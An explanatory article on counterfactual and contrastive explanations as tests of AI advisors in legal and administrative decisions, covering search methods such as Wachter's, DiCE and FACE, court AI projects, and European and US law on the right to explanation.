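# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations as tests of AI advisors in legal decisions

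## What are counterfactual and contrastive explanations, and where does AI advise on legal decisions?

A counterfactual explanation of a decision states a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. A contrastive explanation states why the decision-maker reached this outcome rather than another. Judges and officials use both in ordinary speech without thinking of them as methods. They have become a technical subject because courts and public offices now take advice from learned models, which are programs whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from data rather than from a programmer. Nobody can read such a rule like a statute, but one can change the facts of a case, run the program again and compare the results.

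An AI advisor here is a system that either decides a case alone or produces a score, prediction, recommendation or draft that a judge or official uses in deciding it. A person who loses her case on such advice may want to know what went against her. A court administration that wants to adopt the system is concerned with whether it follows the law across thousands of cases. Counterfactual and contrastive explanations might help both, but the administration may learn very little from an explanation that satisfies the person.

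### A benefit for hospital visits

Much of the argument is easier to follow with a rule that leaves no doubt about the right answer. In 1993, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon introduced such a rule for a fictional welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) restates the rule as a logical conjunction, so a person is eligible if and only if all six of these conditions hold.

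1. The claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has less than £3,000 in capital resources.
6. The claimant lives at the right distance from the hospital: under 50 miles for an in-patient, 50 miles or more for an out-patient.

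Under the law, the outcome of every claim depends on twelve facts, counting the five contributions separately. These are the legally material facts. Anything else in the file, such as the claimant's religion, is an extra-legal factor and must not affect the outcome. Steging and colleagues gave each artificial claim in their data 52 further features that are irrelevant to eligibility.

Which facts are material depends on the law in question. Sex matters under this rule because a woman of 62 has reached pension age and a man of 62 has not, even though sex is the usual example of something that should not count. The sixth condition looks odd as social policy but is useful for testing, because moving from 40 miles away to 60 makes the spouse of an in-patient ineligible for the benefit and the spouse of an out-patient eligible.

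In the base case, a 58-year-old woman meets the other five conditions, but the office refuses her claim. If she had been 60, with everything else the same, she would have received the benefit.

### Three sentences from an imagined ruling

If the office writes to her, "Had the claimant been 60, the office would have granted the benefit," it is giving a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines such explanations of automated decisions in the same form: a system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other, stated values and everything else had stayed constant. In the paper's example, a lender turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the applicant with an income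 of £45,000.

Under this definition, an explanation describes how the output depends on facts outside the system and need not describe the system's internal workings. Wachter and colleagues therefore think a lay person can use one even where the model contains millions of variables. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. The woman of 58 would have received the benefit at 60, at 75, or as a man of 65. Wachter and colleagues prefer changes that are as small as possible, which they describe with the philosophers' phrase "closest possible world", but they add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful. Some facts are easier to alter than others, and a person may be better served by several different counterfactuals.

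A counterfactual statement can also be true of a system that reasons from bad grounds. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" correctly explains his belief but gives nobody a reason to share it.

The letter might instead read, "The office refuses the benefit, rather than granting it, because the claimant is 58 and pension age for a woman is 60." This is a contrastive explanation, and its foil is the alternative it mentions, granting the benefit. With this foil, the contrastive and counterfactual explanations are nearly the same, but they differ when the foil changes. Suppose the office could also hold a claim open for anyone within a year of pension age. The answer to "why did you refuse me rather than hold my claim open?" would then be that she is more than a year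 short of pension age. Her age is still the reason, but under a different rule with a different threshold, so a letter that explained only why she did not get the money would not answer her question.

A third sentence could appear in the same letter: "The office ran a second claim, identical except that the claimant was 60, and the system approved it." This describes a paired-case test, in which a tester gives a system two versions of a case that differ in a chosen respect and compares the outputs. Here the law requires the two outcomes to differ, so this is a should-change test. If the tester instead changes the claimant's religion, or makes her 57 rather than 58, the law requires the same outcome, so this is a should-not-change test. Counterfactual explanations make the same kind of comparison, but they start from an outcome and look for a change that would reverse it, whereas the tester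 uses the law to choose a change and then observes the outcome.

### Explaining, justifying and auditing

Explaining an outcome means saying accurately what it depended on, while justifying it in law means showing that the law supports it. Justification requires a rationale, which Steging and colleagues define as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. An audit examines the system behind the decision across many cases, including cases that nobody has brought yet.

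Two hypothetical systems show how much these tasks can differ. In the first, an AI advisor applies every condition correctly except that it uses a pension age of 60 for everyone. It refuses the woman of 58. The explanation "at 60 you would have received it" is true and the refusal is lawful, so she has no grounds for complaint. Her file doesn't show that the same system would wrongly grant the benefit to a man of 62, and an auditor would find the error only by running his case.

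Suppose next that the system ignores age and refuses everyone from her postcode. The law does require a refusal in her case, so an official could add a correct paragraph on pension age to the letter. That paragraph would justify the outcome but not explain it, because the system would still have refused her at 60. A truthful counterfactual would name the postcode, and she would have good grounds to object to the system even though she would lose the claim. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually drives the output.

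Wachter and colleagues want their explanations to help a person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better result next time. All three aims serve the person affected rather than an auditor, who has different needs. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) make a related distinction between specific explanations, which account for a single output, and general ones, which cover how a system usually treats its inputs, how well it performs and how people have tested it. Specific explanations are the obvious place to look for what a litigant can contest, though what the law requires of explanations is a separate question.

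For the audit, Steging and colleagues borrow a method from software engineering, where developers test one component at a time with inputs whose right answer they know. They assemble claims that satisfy every condition except one, which varies, so a system can do well only if it has learned that condition. The base case has this form. If the claimant were 58, abroad and unmarried, the file would be much less useful, because correcting her age would not reverse the refusal. In experiments on the benefit rule, some models scored well overall but still got some conditions wrong.

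### AI advisors in use

Metikoš (2024), in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, observes that development is heading towards systems that support human judges rather than replace them. Public discussion, however, often turns to the "robot judge". Four kinds of these support systems matter for what follows, and a paired-case test would compare something different in each.

Risk scores in criminal justice estimate how likely a person is to offend again. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention OxRec, which Sweden uses to predict inmates' risk of reoffending. COMPAS, an older and better-known tool, supplied such scores to judges in the United States. Because the output is a number, someone has to decide how large a difference between two scores counts as a change. The judge still decides the sentence, so a changed fact can change the score without changing the sentence.

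Scoring systems in administration and credit sort claimants and applicants by eligibility or reliability, and they come closest to the hospital benefit. Metikoš gives the example of EXPERTIUS, a Mexican system that determined whether a litigant was eligible for social security. He describes it in the past tense, so the example doesn't establish that the system is still in use. In credit, an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria led to a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. According to Mreža, in *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, the senior English judge Geoffrey Vos has suggested that AI could save time on "mostly mechanical" decisions, including those about pensions and benefits.

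Outcome predictors estimate how a court will decide. ADELE, a pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges, analyses case law and can predict results, but Metikoš and van Domselaar note that it cannot explain specific predictions; users get a general description of the system instead. They contrast it with INACIA in Brazil, where a language model sorts cases into "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" and "inconclusive" and then gives reasons for the label. A predictor is accurate when it matches what judges do, including what they do wrongly, so an accurate predictor can still fail a should-change test that takes the law as its standard.

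The newest AI advisors are language models that draft rulings. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the District Court of Rotterdam is piloting a model that helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases. In June 2026, SUD.UA's *California Courts Are Testing an Artificial Intelligence System to Assist Judges* (2026) relayed a report that one of California's largest courts was testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that drafts rulings, mainly in civil cases. Other court tools use language models without drafting rulings. The Supreme Court of Korea began piloting a system in February 2026 that helps judges and staff find and review legal materials, according to Financial News in *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (2026). The materials it finds could still influence a ruling, but the system doesn't propose an outcome to compare.

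### Frankfurt, Estonia and Taiwan

Three court projects have become standard examples of machine judging, and the current position of each is more modest than its reputation.

Frankfurt's local court worked with IBM to develop FraUKe, a "judgment configurator" for claims by air passengers. A document of the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landtag NRW) describes it as a program that analyses pleadings, extracts data from them and suggests blocks of text for judgments. The governments of Hesse and Brandenburg later signed a declaration of intent to use it, according to the Brandenburg Ministry of Justice's announcement, *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“*. But the official German survey of April 2026, the *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* of the Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte (the presidents of the higher regional courts), lists FraUKe as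 a completed project that produced a demonstrator in 2022.

Similar projects are under way elsewhere in Germany. The local court of Erding in Bavaria is piloting a system that takes data from the statement of claim and drafts judgments in selected air-passenger cases. OLGA, which helps the higher regional courts of Stuttgart and Karlsruhe with mass litigation over diesel cars, is in live operation. MAKI, which structures and compares the contents of files in mass proceedings, is still being tested.

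The story that Estonia was designing a robot judge for small claims began with a *Wired* article in March 2019, and several legal scholars went on to discuss it. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading and denied that such a project, or even the ambition for one, had existed. The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure for money claims that then accounted for around half of all civil cases.

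That has since partly happened. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2025), computer-generated payment orders now issue automatically for claims of up to €8,000, based on information the parties supply, and can be enforced like judgments. People still handle some functions, such as determining jurisdiction and checking that documents have reached the parties. The Institute describes algorithms that prepare the orders and does not mention a model trained on past rulings. If the rule is handwritten, an auditor can read it as well as test it. The official description includes no express notice to the parties that a semi-automatic process produces the initial decision.

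Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, came closest to having a machine write whole judgments. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the system used the language model MT5, trained on rulings from 1996 to 2021, and would cover drink-driving and aiding fraud. The Judicial Yuan first planned a pilot for September 2023, and Winkler Partners, in *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, stressed that the judge could adopt or change the draft. Mreža later described the system as a tool that Taiwan had tested, so it is unclear whether any court uses it now.

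According to Taipei Times, the judge would first enter whether the defendant was guilty and whether he had confessed, and the model would then write the ruling. Because the verdict is an input, changing the other facts cannot change it, so a paired-case test would have to compare the reasons given in the draft rulings.

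## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

The hospital benefit has six written conditions, so anyone who knows the rule can work out what would have reversed a refusal. A learned model has no such list, so a program has to search for a counterfactual. It changes the facts of the case, runs the model on each changed version, and looks for one that gets the other outcome while differing little from the original. Methods differ in how they define a small difference and in which changed cases they allow the search to consider.

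An invented risk score for defendants awaiting trial is simple enough to work by hand:

z = 0.8 × missed hearings + 0.6 × pending charge − 0.05 × (age − 20) − 1

A pending charge counts as 1 and no pending charge as 0. The system reports "high risk" when z is 0 or more. For a defendant aged 24 with two missed hearings and a pending charge, z = 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.0, so the system reports "high risk".

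Several changes would bring him below the line. With no missed hearings, he would score −0.6. With one missed hearing and no pending charge, he would score −0.4. If he were 45 with the same record, he would score −0.05. All three statements are true of the score, but a short letter to him might contain only one, so somebody needs a way to choose.

### The search for the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues choose by distance, and they find the nearest change by turning ordinary training around. In training, a program holds the cases fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until the outputs fit the known answers. To find a counterfactual, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the case. It looks for the altered case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

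λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the altered case, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, and y′ is the target output. The squared term grows as the output moves away from y′, and the distance d grows as x′ moves away from x. The number λ sets how heavily the squared term counts relative to the distance. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

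Suppose the target for the defendant is −0.05, just below the line, and that one missed hearing, one pending charge and ten years of age each count as a distance of 1. At λ = 0.5 the original case has the smallest sum, because any change adds more distance than it takes off the penalty for missing the target. At λ = 1 the version with the smallest sum has one missed hearing, but it scores 0.2 and is still high risk. At λ = 100 the penalty is so large that the search ends at one missed hearing and an age of 29, which scores −0.05. This combination is at a distance of 1.5 from the real case, nearer than any of the three changes above.

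With three features, one can try every combination. For a larger model, the program repeatedly takes small steps that reduce the sum. It may get stuck at a point where every small step increases the sum, even though a lower sum exists elsewhere, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

They suggest this distance as a first choice, which users should refine for the task:

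d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The program divides the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values in the data and the feature's median value. A ten-year change in age therefore counts for more if most people are about the same age than if ages vary widely. A few extreme values hardly affect the MAD. The program then adds up the scaled changes without squaring them, which tends to produce explanations that change few features.

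The choice of distance had a large effect when Wachter and colleagues tried the method on law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One black student had a grade-point average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28. With an unweighted squared distance, the search gave this student a race of −0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, it returned a white student with a grade-point average of 5.3. For the same student and model, the MAD-weighted distance gave a white student with the original grade-point average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 33.5.

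### Several answers instead of one

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for several counterfactuals at once. Their method, DiCE, keeps the penalties for missing the desired outcome and for distance from the original case, and adds a reward for counterfactuals that differ from each other. For two counterfactuals, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them, so it is 0 if they are identical. On the scale above, "no missed hearings" and "one missed hearing and no pending charge" are 2 apart, which gives a reward of 0.89. The reward for "age 45" and "age 46" is only 0.17.

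DiCE also drops the squared penalty, because a counterfactual only needs to cross the threshold by a safe margin, and pulling its output further towards an ideal value would require unnecessary changes. For categories such as race or type of charge, DiCE counts any change as 1, since no category is obviously closer than another.

Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including one from COMPAS, the American risk score. Almost all the answers it returned were distinct and reversed the prediction, while the simpler methods they compared it with often produced duplicates when many answers were requested. But its answers were further from the original case, because a varied set has to include more distant ones.

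In one COMPAS example from Mothilal and colleagues, their model predicted that an African-American woman over 45 with ten earlier offences and a felony charge would reoffend. One counterfactual changed only her race, to Caucasian. Another gave her nine earlier offences and a misdemeanour charge. She can make neither change, and the researchers expect users to mark such features as fixed so that the search does not change them. That would make the list of counterfactuals more practical for her, but it would also remove the one that changes her race, which an auditor would most want to see.

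### Plausible cases and possible steps

The nearest altered case may describe a person who could hardly exist. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, imagine a life insurance applicant with a severe disability whom a system advises to do more sport. Their method accepts as counterfactuals only cases that are already in the data. It links each case to similar ones, treats links as longer where the data are sparse, and removes links that require an impossible change, such as becoming younger. It then finds the shortest route from the applicant's case to one that the model classifies favourably with enough confidence and that lies where the data are dense enough.

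The result is a series of intermediate cases leading to a final one. A low-skilled mortgage applicant would see a route through better qualifications, not just an instruction to double her salary. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where a zero turned gradually into an eight, so their experiments don't show whether real applicants could follow such routes. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes a less restrictive filter that allows invented cases if they lie in a sufficiently dense region of the data.

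Either filter could hinder an audit, because legal rules apply to unusual people too, and a model is more likely to make errors on cases that were rare in its training data.

A change may be plausible but impossible for the person to make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things she can act on. The user of their program first lists the permitted changes. For instance, changes to age are excluded, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The program then looks for the permitted change that reverses the decision and minimizes a cost function, which the user also supplies. It works only for linear models, which add up weighted features as the risk score does. But it can prove that no permitted change would reverse the decision, whereas a search like that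 of Wachter and colleagues can fail to find such a change without proving that none exists.

The defendant has no recourse. He cannot undo the missed hearings or change his age. The prosecution might drop the pending charge, but he would still score 0.4. If he then missed no more hearings and nobody altered the model, his score would fall below the cutoff when he turned 33. Ustun and colleagues also run their program across a whole population to estimate how many people a model leaves without recourse and how hard it would be for the others to change their decisions. This turns a method for explaining individual decisions into an audit of the model. The audit tests whether people can change the model's decisions, but not whether the model follows the law.

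### Changes that bring other changes

All these searches can go wrong by treating features as independent. Mothilal and colleagues checked their results on income data for two impossible changes: obtaining a higher degree without getting older, and moving to a lower level of education. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education failed the check, including about half of those for people who already had advanced degrees. To remedy this, the researchers discarded the impossible cases after the search.

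A more thorough approach is to start with an action and work out what else it would change. According to *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed replacing the nearest counterfactual with the smallest intervention. This requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. The program sets the feature the person acts on, recalculates every feature that depends on it, and then runs the decision model.

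Suppose both of the defendant's missed hearings were in the pending case. If the program removes the charge but leaves the hearings, he scores 0.4 and remains high risk. But if the prosecutor had never brought that charge, there would have been no hearings to miss, and he would score −1.2. "Without the pending charge, you would not have been high risk" is therefore false if the missed hearings stay in the record and true if they disappear with the charge. The first calculation shows how the score responds when only the charge changes, which is what an auditor checking the weight of a pending charge needs to know. The defendant may care more about what would have happened if he had never been charged.

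Somebody also has to supply the causal equations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the true causal model as unknown. Wachter and colleagues knowingly assume that features are independent. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that people may use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, where one wrong entry need not affect the others. This is a good defence for clerical errors, such as a hearing recorded against the wrong man, but a much weaker one when the explanation is meant as advice.

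### Who decides what is near?

Which change is nearest for the defendant depends on the number the program divides age by. This table compares two scales for age, with a missed hearing and a pending charge each counted as 1.

| Change | New score | Distance if age is divided by 10 | Distance if age is divided by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed hearings | −0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| One missed hearing, no pending charge | −0.4 | 2 | 2 |
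| Age 45 | −0.05 | 2.1 | 1.75 |
| One missed hearing, age 29 | −0.05 | 1.5 | 1.42 |

When the scale for age is 10, the two changes to his record tie for nearest and age comes last, not counting the mixed change in the last row. At 12, age comes first. If the program uses the MAD, the scale could differ this much simply because defendants' ages vary more in one county than in another. The same man with the same score would then get a letter about his conduct in one county and about his age in the other. The mixed change, if counted, is nearest at both scales, but it no longer is if the scale for age falls below 5 or rises above 16.

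Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that in credit decisions the spread of the data does not measure how hard a change is for the applicant. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, while a competitor's data make it $10,000, so the two could explain the same refusal differently. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure difficulty in money, effort or time, but they point out that the same change can be easy for one person and hard for another.

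They also object to the choice of features. An applicant told only that she needs a higher income might take a better-paid job and lose as much as she gains, because the model also counts length of employment. A search for easy changes can also hide that a decision depended largely on something she cannot change, such as her race. Wachter and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that a counterfactual that changes race can reveal that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

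Barocas and colleagues think these choices give power to whoever writes the explanation. A lender could explain how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate most profitable to itself, and the applicant might never learn that a cheaper loan was possible. In the bail example, an official who would rather not discuss age could choose a scale that keeps it out of the letter without making the letter false.

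Several of the methods above partly address this objection. An office can give people a varied set of counterfactuals, let them try out changes in an interactive tool, or ask what they are willing and able to change. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) develops the last idea. Barocas and colleagues find these approaches promising but doubt that companies will go far with them, because an outsider with enough counterfactuals could reconstruct the model. They also worry that an office can tailor its advice only by collecting more private information. At a minimum, they want decision-makers to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to explain in the person's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

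A court has a weaker case for secrecy than a lender, though it may have bought its system from a company that wants to protect it. Disclosure would let the defendant's lawyer ask for the distances at another scale, but it would not produce a correct scale. Probably nothing could, because the data don't settle how many years of age should count as much as one missed hearing. An auditor can partly avoid the problem with a should-change test, which uses the law instead of a distance to choose the fact to alter. Logical definitions of minimal sets of facts also don't use a distance, but *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds them generally intractable to compute.

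### When the case is a written text

The risk score takes each fact as a separate input, but a language model that drafts rulings takes prose. Wachter and colleagues mention an early method for documents, by Martens and Provost, which looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website "adult". They note that it does not extend easily to adding words. Deletion is even less suitable for a statement of facts, where removing one word can make a sentence meaningless or reverse its meaning, as when "not" is removed from "did not attend".

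Similarity in wording is also a poor guide to choosing a counterfactual. In image recognition, changes too small for a person to notice can make a model classify a picture differently, apparently because the altered picture is no longer quite like a real one. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it matters at least as much that a counterfactual comes from a possible world as that it is close to the original. They call for more research before anyone relies on counterfactuals for such complex data, and the same caution seems to apply just as well to legal prose.

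The practical solution is to choose a change to the facts and then rewrite the text to fit. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe systems that represent past cases as sets of facts. They illustrate the kinds of explanation with a driver fined for not stopping at a red light. The counterfactual explanation is that he would have avoided the fine by stopping. A semi-factual explanation identifies a fact that could have been different without affecting the outcome, perhaps the colour of the car.

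Suppose the defendant's file reads: "He is 24 and lives with his parents. He failed to attend on 3 March and again on 9 June, when the judge issued a warrant. His lawyer says that he was in hospital on the second date. A theft charge is pending." To produce a version with one missed hearing, an editor has to state that he attended in June and remove the warrant and the excuse. If the editor only deleted "and again on 9 June", the warrant would seem to follow from the March hearing, and the lawyer would be excusing an absence that never happened. Changing his age to 45 means editing only one number, but a reader may see a man of 45 who lives with his parents differently from a man of 24 who does.

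The rewriting can itself affect the output. If the edited file is shorter, or no longer mentions a hospital, the model may be responding to that and not to the number of missed hearings. To check for this, the editor can rewrite the original in the new style without changing any material fact and run that version too. If the output changes there as well, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of missed hearings. The editor can also word the change in several ways and see whether the result holds.

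Scale is a problem here too, because counting altered words would make the change of age far smaller than the change to one missed hearing. It is therefore better to count altered facts. But a lawyer might count the June absence, the warrant and the hospital stay as one fact or as three, and which change is nearest could depend on her choice.

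## What must an explanation of a legal decision contain?

A counterfactual can be true and easy to act on but still omit something the person has a right to know. What she has a right to know depends on who decided her case and how. In Europe, an organisation that decides by machine must explain how the machine used her data. Judges have a much older duty to give reasons, and those reasons must apply the law and address the parties' arguments.

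### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency sent CK a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good.

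CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received it. The agency sent her nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. When CK challenged this, the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

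The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. It reasoned that the right exists to let a person give her view of an automated decision and contest it, and she can hardly do either without understanding the reasons for the decision.

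Because of the same purpose, the judges held that an agency cannot comply by just handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The agency also cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used.

In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the CJEU said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is weaker than a general approval of counterfactual explanations, because the CJEU left the finding to the national court and was discussing credit profiles like CK's. It also described something fuller than one counterfactual. If a benefits office writes only "At 60 you would have received the benefit", the claimant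 learns that her age mattered, but she can't tell whether the system also used her savings, her address or her religion. A list of the data used, with the effect of changing each item, would tell her much more.

The words "actually applied" add a requirement of faithfulness. CK had received an explanation that was easy to understand but apparently had nothing to do with the assessment that lost her the contract. The CJEU held that, if the Vienna court was right about the two results, the agency had to explain the difference between them. This amounts to a contrastive explanation of why the agency rated her as a bad risk for the operator rather than as the good one it had described to her, with the score CK had received as the foil. Repeating that all her data had equal weight wouldn't explain the difference, because equal weighting had supposedly produced the good score.

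CK would still have had trouble checking any answer. The expert therefore wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Those scores could have shown whether the explanation was accurate, but they were other people's personal data, and the agency claimed that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that disputed material must go to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge could therefore compare a counterfactual with the real calculation even if CK saw only the counterfactual, though auditors who want to examine a whole system need broader access.

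### What remains open for court rulings

CK's case was about a private credit score, and the CJEU did not consider how the same right would apply to a judge's ruling. The GDPR covers much of what courts do with personal data, but risk scores that authorities use in criminal proceedings mostly fall under a separate directive on law enforcement. Governments may also legislate to restrict the right to an explanation where this is necessary and proportionate to protect judicial independence and judicial proceedings. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant could not simply take a dispute about a court's AI advisor to the authority that helped CK.

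People also contest different things. CK wanted to know how the agency had used her data. Suppose instead that a woman claims the hospital benefit for visits to her partner of thirty years and argues that "spouse" should include him. "Had you been married, you would have received the benefit" is true and intelligible, and it identifies the reason her claim failed. But she already knew she was unmarried. She wanted to know why the office reads "spouse" so narrowly, and showing her how the outcome would change with different data doesn't explain that.

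### When a human signs the decision

The right that CK used is tied to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects. Most AI advisors leave the final decision to a judge or official, so the article may seem nearly irrelevant to them.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, makes that less certain. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which elements it used and how it weighted them. It said its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court found, however, that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

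The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew "strongly" on it. If the score had counted as mere preparation, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

An official's signature therefore doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies. The AI advisor's output may well count as the decision in law if an office refuses nearly every claim the advisor marks as ineligible, but it probably doesn't if officials read the files and often depart from the advice. The CJEU gave no percentage for how often officials must follow the advice, and a high rate of agreement is imperfect evidence, since an official may agree with good advice after checking it carefully.

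It is also unclear how well the argument carries over to a court that runs its own system. The judges were worried that one organisation would hold the information while another had the duty to explain, and a single court would have both. Their more general concern still applies, because an office could otherwise avoid Article 22 by calling every machine decision preparatory.

If Article 22 applies, the office must do more than explain, because the article prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A public body would normally need such legislation, which must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the outcome. The article also restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and religion, though discrimination law has separate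 tests for using these.

These rules may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 depends less than the GDPR on whether a human made the decision. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) compares the Act's Article 86 with the GDPR. Under Article 86, a person affected by certain decisions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this covers decisions based on a system's output even with a human in the loop. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system,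 so a litigant would ask the court or office rather than the software company.

The right is limited to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Prajescu and Confalonieri treat AI in the legal context as high-risk generally, which is a little too broad. A tool that only removes names from judgments falls outside the category, and the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

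Telling the 58-year-old woman who claimed the hospital benefit "At 60 you would have received it" would convey a main element of the decision. The office would still have to tell her what the AI advisor did, because the counterfactual is true whether the advisor checked all six conditions and proposed a refusal that the official signed unread, or only extracted her date of birth from the form.

Douglas doubts that anyone can reliably explain complex models. He argues that methods such as Shapley values and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, only approximate the model's reasoning. His objection is weaker against a single counterfactual, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed facts and see whether the output changes. It matters more if the office presents that one comparison as the system's general rule.

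It is uncertain whether people can already use Article 86. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, came into force six days earlier and postponed many of them. Under the amended *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to systems of the kind listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, although the general starting date is still 2 August 2026.

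Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which that postponement doesn't cover, so on a literal reading the right already exists. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so an office could reply that, until December 2027, it has no high-risk system to explain. It might also lack the necessary information, because the software company's duty to supply instructions for use is also postponed. A court will probably have to decide whether people can use the right before December 2027.

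### Secret scores and credit notices in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of either European right. People who object to a public body's algorithm usually argue that its use denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing contained COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the software had weighted his answers.

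The court upheld the sentence. It thought it was enough that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score. For future cases, it required written warnings that the method is secret and that the tool has limits, including concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. Judges may not let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give reasons besides the score that independently support the sentence.

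The trial judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. This counterfactual about the advice itself was important to the claim that COMPAS had not decided the case. Nobody could test it, because the judge could not forget the scores and sentence Loomis again, the way one can rerun a program without a certain input. The case therefore depended partly on an untestable statement. Loomis also never learned what would have changed his score.

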